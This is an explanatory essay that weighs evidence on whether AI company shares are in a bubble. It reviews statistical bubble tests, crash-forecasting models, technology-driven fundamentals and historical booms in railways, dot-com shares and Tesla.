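The standard test assumes that the typical size of daily or monthly price shocks stays the same. For AI shares it varies a lot, and a burst of volatility can look like explosive growth. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) corrects for this by scaling the test statistic with an estimate of average volatility up to each date. It also uses different thresholds for the start and end of a bubble, because prices behave differently once they have exploded. Its windows always begin at the first observation, and the method allows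 only one bubble per share.

They applied it to the daily share prices of twelve companies between 2018 and 2026. They counted a bubble as started only if the statistic stayed above its threshold for two months.

| Company | Main episode found |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, unfinished when the data ended |
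| Alphabet | From October 2025, unfinished |
| Micron | From October 2025, unfinished |

Meta, Palantir, Broadcom and ASML had shorter episodes, while Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had no sustained one. Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

For the years since 2022, an older test without the volatility correction classified eleven of the twelve shares as explosive, while the new test classified six. Sarkar and Wells consider eleven implausible, but nobody knows the right number. Simulations are a better check because the researcher knows when each bubble began. When volatility varied most, the new test identified 66% of bubble starts, a fairly small improvement on the older test's 62%.

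The threshold for a bubble's start is also lenient. A random walk would exceed it about 10% of the time, so we should expect roughly one false alarm among twelve shares. Sarkar and Wells calculated 95% confidence intervals for the strength of the explosive growth, and only Micron's excluded a random walk. The dates are uncertain too, since another chart in the same paper puts Nvidia's bubble between January and August 2024.

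Nvidia's share price was still high after the episode that ended in September 2024. According to Sarkar and Wells's own figures, it reached about $147 that November, and the company was worth about $4.5 trillion in March 2026.

Other researchers disagree about the Nasdaq index as well as the companies. Basele, Phillips and Shi, in *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom*, found explosive behaviour in both the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), reports signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, ran the Phillips test on monthly Nasdaq prices from 1975 to 2025 and found no explosive behaviour after March 2000. The test does not require an estimate of fundamental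 value, but its results for AI shares depend on the choice of sample, the frequency of the data and the treatment of volatility.

Even a correct bubble warning may be of little use to an investor. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the dot-com bubble to April 1995. The Nasdaq then rose for almost five years, and at the bottom of the crash in October 2002 it was still higher than it had been in April 1995.

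### Forecasting the date of a crash

Log-periodic power law models are more ambitious, because they try to predict when a bubble will end. They fit this curve to the logarithm of the price:

ln P = A + B(t_c − t)ᵐ + C(t_c − t)ᵐ cos[ω ln(t_c − t) + φ]

The critical date t_c is when the boom should end. As it approaches, the price grows at an ever faster rate, and the cosine term adds swings that come closer together. In theory, investors who copy one another produce both effects.

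Wang and Chen warn that these models need careful calibration. The curve has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price charts without a bubble. The forecasting record is mixed. In July 2009 a team including Didier Sornette, a physicist who helped develop the method, forecast that the boom in Chinese shares would end that month. The Shanghai index peaked in early August and lost more than 20% within weeks. But in 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou forecast that American shares would keep falling into 2004, and share prices were rising strongly by mid-2003.

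### When fundamental value itself explodes

Suppose the $20 in the example comes from a product the company is developing, not from a bubble. The product will be worth $93 to shareholders if it launches in ten years, and each year there is a 10% chance that the project fails. At a discount rate of 5%, this prospect is worth $20 today. As long as the project survives, its value grows by a sixth each year, because the launch is nearer and one more chance of failure has passed. The share price follows the same path as in the bubble example, rising from $120 to $193, and falls back to $100 if the project fails.

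No test using only prices can distinguish these two assets before the tenth year. After that the difference is obvious, because the second company starts paying its owners about $4.67 more a year.

Chen and colleagues simulated share prices with no bubble, in an economy where a new technology speeds up dividend growth for a while and then matures. A test for bubbles that should give false alarms 5% of the time gave them in 93% of simulations when it used share prices with the trend removed, and in all of them when it used price-dividend ratios. Prices rose explosively because the simulated investors correctly foresaw the faster growth.

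The proposed remedy is to remove the part of the price that technology can explain and test what remains for explosive growth. For the AI boom, Chen and colleagues estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with investment in information technology, patents and productivity between 2006 and 2019. They used that relationship to predict the index from 2020 to 2025. The index was on average about 17% below the prediction, and the gap showed no explosive growth. For the dot-com years, the same approach showed explosive growth in the remainder from December 1999 to March 2000, but this result was significant only at the 10% level and disappeared with some other choices of data.

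This result is less reassuring for AI shareholders than it looks, because the adjustment assumes much of what is in dispute. In the AI-era estimate, a 10% rise in technology investment raises the predicted index by about 23%, compared with about 4% in the dot-com estimate. If companies build too many data centres because investors are too enthusiastic, the method treats the excess as a reason for higher share prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They found no statistical sign that share returns drove their technology measures, but they conclude only that no explosive component remains after the adjustment and do not claim to have ruled out speculation.

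Their results for single companies have a similar weakness. Before any adjustment, the test flagged Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia. After they adjusted for each company's revenue and research spending, it still flagged Tesla and also flagged Apple. It no longer flagged Nvidia, because Nvidia's revenue had grown explosively too. But in an earnings bubble the revenue itself cannot last, so adjusting for it can hide the bubble.

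### Forty industries that doubled

Another approach is to collect many steep price rises and see what came next. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You did this for American industries in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). LeCompte's *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns* explains that an industry qualified if its shares had risen by more than 100% in two years, had beaten the market by more than 100% over the same period, and had risen by at least 50% over five years. A crash meant a fall of 40% or more within the next two years. Selecting industries by past prices alone avoids the common mistake of studying only the booms that ended badly.

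Of the 40 run-ups that had qualified since 1928, 21 ended in a crash and 19 did not, according to The Irrelevant Investor, an investment blog. For industries that had beaten the market by only 50%, the chance of a crash was about one in five. A steep rise is therefore a warning of a crash, but with only 40 cases, the true frequency of crashes after such run-ups could easily be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

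Average returns after a run-up were nevertheless unremarkable, because some of the industries that did not crash did extremely well. Health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for another three years. If each of the 21 crashing industries lost 40% over two years, the other 19 would need to gain 86% on average for the group to earn a normal 20%, and health care did far better than that.

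Someone who sold every industry after it doubled would have avoided many crashes without earning more on average. This supports Fama's doubt that anyone can predict the "strong decline" in his definition of a bubble. Greenwood and his co-authors reply that investors can use more than the size of the price rise, because run-ups with high volatility, many new share issues and accelerating prices were more likely to end badly. The AI boom has at least one of these features, given the size of SpaceX's and Anthropic's share sales. But with so few past cases, it is easy to find features that the crashes shared by chance.

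### A rise and fall without mispricing

In a 2009 paper, Pastor and Veronesi offer a reason why shares in a new technology might crash even if investors never make a mistake, which is that the kind of uncertainty changes as the technology spreads. In their earlier work on the Nasdaq, by contrast, uncertainty about growth raised prices.

At first, only a few small companies use a new technology. If it fails, they suffer, but the rest of the economy is barely affected. Diversified investors can ignore this risk, so they do not require an extra return for bearing it. But if the technology does well, the whole economy begins to adopt it, and everyone's income comes to depend on how well it works. Investors can no longer diversify the risk away, so they require a higher return and will pay less for the same expected cash.

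Suppose investors expect a company to pay $4 next year and 3% more each year after that. At a discount rate of 8%, the company is worth $80. Good news about the technology raises next year's expected payment to $6 and the value to $120. Then adoption spreads and the discount rate rises to 11%. The company is now worth $75, a fall of more than a third, although investors still expect $6.

The fall looks predictable only because we study technologies that the economy did adopt. When the price was $120, investors did not know whether the technology would spread or remain a niche product, so they could not have made money by betting on the fall. Pastor and Veronesi find support for their predictions in American railway shares from 1830 to 1861 and internet-era shares from 1992 to 2005. The pattern should be strongest when a technology is very uncertain and spreads quickly, and AI fits both descriptions.

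Distinguishing this from a bubble requires knowing why the price fell. If Pastor and Veronesi are right, technology shares should move more closely with the rest of the market as adoption spreads, and a higher required return should account for much of the fall. A higher required return cannot have caused all of the dot-com crash, because the profits of Nasdaq companies turned into losses in 2000. The fall in AI shares on 4 December 2026 also fits their account poorly. Most companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, which suggests that investors were worried more about AI companies' sales than about economy-wide risk.

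Evidence of a bubble would have to show that investors ignored information they had. The clearest case is when claims on the same cash flows trade at different prices, as with 3Com and Palm. Another is when investors rely on demand forecasts that could not come true, as may have happened in the British railway boom.

### What buyers of railways and internet shares received

Judging a past boom fairly requires counting the companies that failed as well as those that survived. Amazon made its early shareholders rich, but most people who bought internet shares in 2000 bought shares in other companies.

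British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Several leading lines paid dividends of 10% in 1844, and investors hoped that new lines would do as well. By 1860, Britain's railways as a whole were earning about 4% a year on the money investors had put into them. At a required return of 5%, £100 of railway capital is worth £200 if it earns 10% forever and £80 if it earns 4%. An investor who paid £200 in the hope of 10% therefore paid two and a half times what the capital was worth at the 4% that railways actually earned.

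That comparison uses hindsight, but Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied the episode closely, argues that the hope was unreasonable even at the time. Reliable figures available in the 1840s showed that traffic would be too light to produce the profits investors expected, but investors ignored those figures for several years. If he is right, the railway boom was a bubble judged by what people could have known, even though railways transformed the country.

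Railway companies in the United States borrowed heavily to build new lines. Many went bankrupt when they tried to sell more bonds than investors wanted, and the panic of 1873 followed, as EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts. New owners bought the track for much less and kept the trains running.

The Nasdaq Composite roughly shows how a whole basket of dot-com-era stocks performed, since failing companies pulled the index down before they left it. The index peaked at 5,049 in March 2000 and did not close above that level until April 2015, when it reached 5,056. An investor who required a return of 10% a year over those fifteen years should have paid only about 1,200 in March 2000, less than a quarter of the actual price. At a required return of 7%, the investor should have paid about 1,800. Dividends, which the index leaves out, would raise both figures somewhat. The same calculation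 at 10% gives a value of about 1,530 for October 2002, so the price of 1,114 at the bottom of the crash that month was too low.

This method uses the 2015 price in place of all the cash that companies would pay out afterwards. Extending it to 2026 would make the dot-com buyers look wiser, but only by valuing their shares at 2026 prices, which are in dispute.

Much of the internet's eventual profit went to companies that the public could not invest in in March 2000. Google was still private, and Facebook did not exist. EconoFact notes that both learned to make money from advertising in the 2000s. Investors who held the index could own them later, but they had to pay the market price.

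### Tesla

Furman told Krugman that in April 2017 he had been sure Tesla was overvalued. The price seemed "insane" to him because Tesla's market value had just overtaken those of Ford and General Motors, which made about 10 million cars a year, while Tesla made fewer than 100,000. The shares have since risen so far that Furman accepts even a future collapse would not prove him right.

Tesla has never paid a dividend, so its early shareholders made their money by selling to later ones, who may have overpaid. The later rise in its price therefore does not by itself show that the 2017 price was fair. Sarkar and Wells found, as did Chen and colleagues, explosive growth in Tesla's price that they could not attribute to volatility or revenue.

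Tesla's 2017 share price was fair in hindsight if the company's true value in late 2026 was only an eighth of its market price. At a required return of 10% a year, a share has to be worth about 2.5 times as much after nine and a half years, and Tesla's price was 21 times as high. Furman had compared the company with carmakers, while investors were paying for businesses that Tesla did not yet have. Comparing Anthropic's value with the present market for software is the same kind of argument, which may be right this time but cannot be conclusive.

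Tesla is also not a fair sample, because it is a single company that Furman remembers for having embarrassed him. For every company like Tesla, there may be several others that seemed absurdly expensive and were in fact overpriced.

### Which lessons apply to AI

AI in 2026 differs from the dot-com boom in some ways that investors find reassuring, but these differences do not protect them from an earnings bubble. Nvidia traded at about 18 times its expected earnings in October, according to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, far below the multiples of leading technology shares in early 2000. Krugman remembers bars in the late 1990s showing financial news instead of sport, and he sees no such popular obsession now. Established companies are doing most of the spending, though they can overbuild as easily as new ones.

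If AI turns out to be like the railway or the internet, these cases are a reasonable guide. A technology can succeed while most of the people who financed it do badly, because builders compete with one another, demand arrives late, or later companies take the profits. The technology itself may also be replaced, as railways replaced many canals. EconoFact suggests that the same could happen to today's language models.

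Earlier technology booms are much less informative about AI that replaces labour generally. Railways and the internet made workers more productive, and workers still received most of the income, so profits could not grow much faster than the economy for long. If machines could do nearly all the work, profits could outgrow the economy by far more, and no past share returns reflect such an outcome.

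Past booms also cannot show how likely a new technology is to make human labour unnecessary. Suppose that every technology boom had a 5% chance of doing so. Twenty booms in a row would pass without it about 36% of the time, so such a history is compatible with a chance large enough to matter enormously to share prices. The same history does count against the view that such a transformation is a normal result of great excitement about a new technology. If the chance had been 20% each time, twenty booms in a row would pass without it only about 1% of the time.

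The evidence from earlier booms about who receives the gains is easier to apply to AI. Competition between suppliers, new entrants and overbuilding can reduce profits whether companies sell train tickets or software that does accounting. An investor who expects AI to replace labour can reasonably reject the railway boom as a guide to the size of the gains, but needs a separate reason to reject it as a guide to how much of them shareholders will receive.
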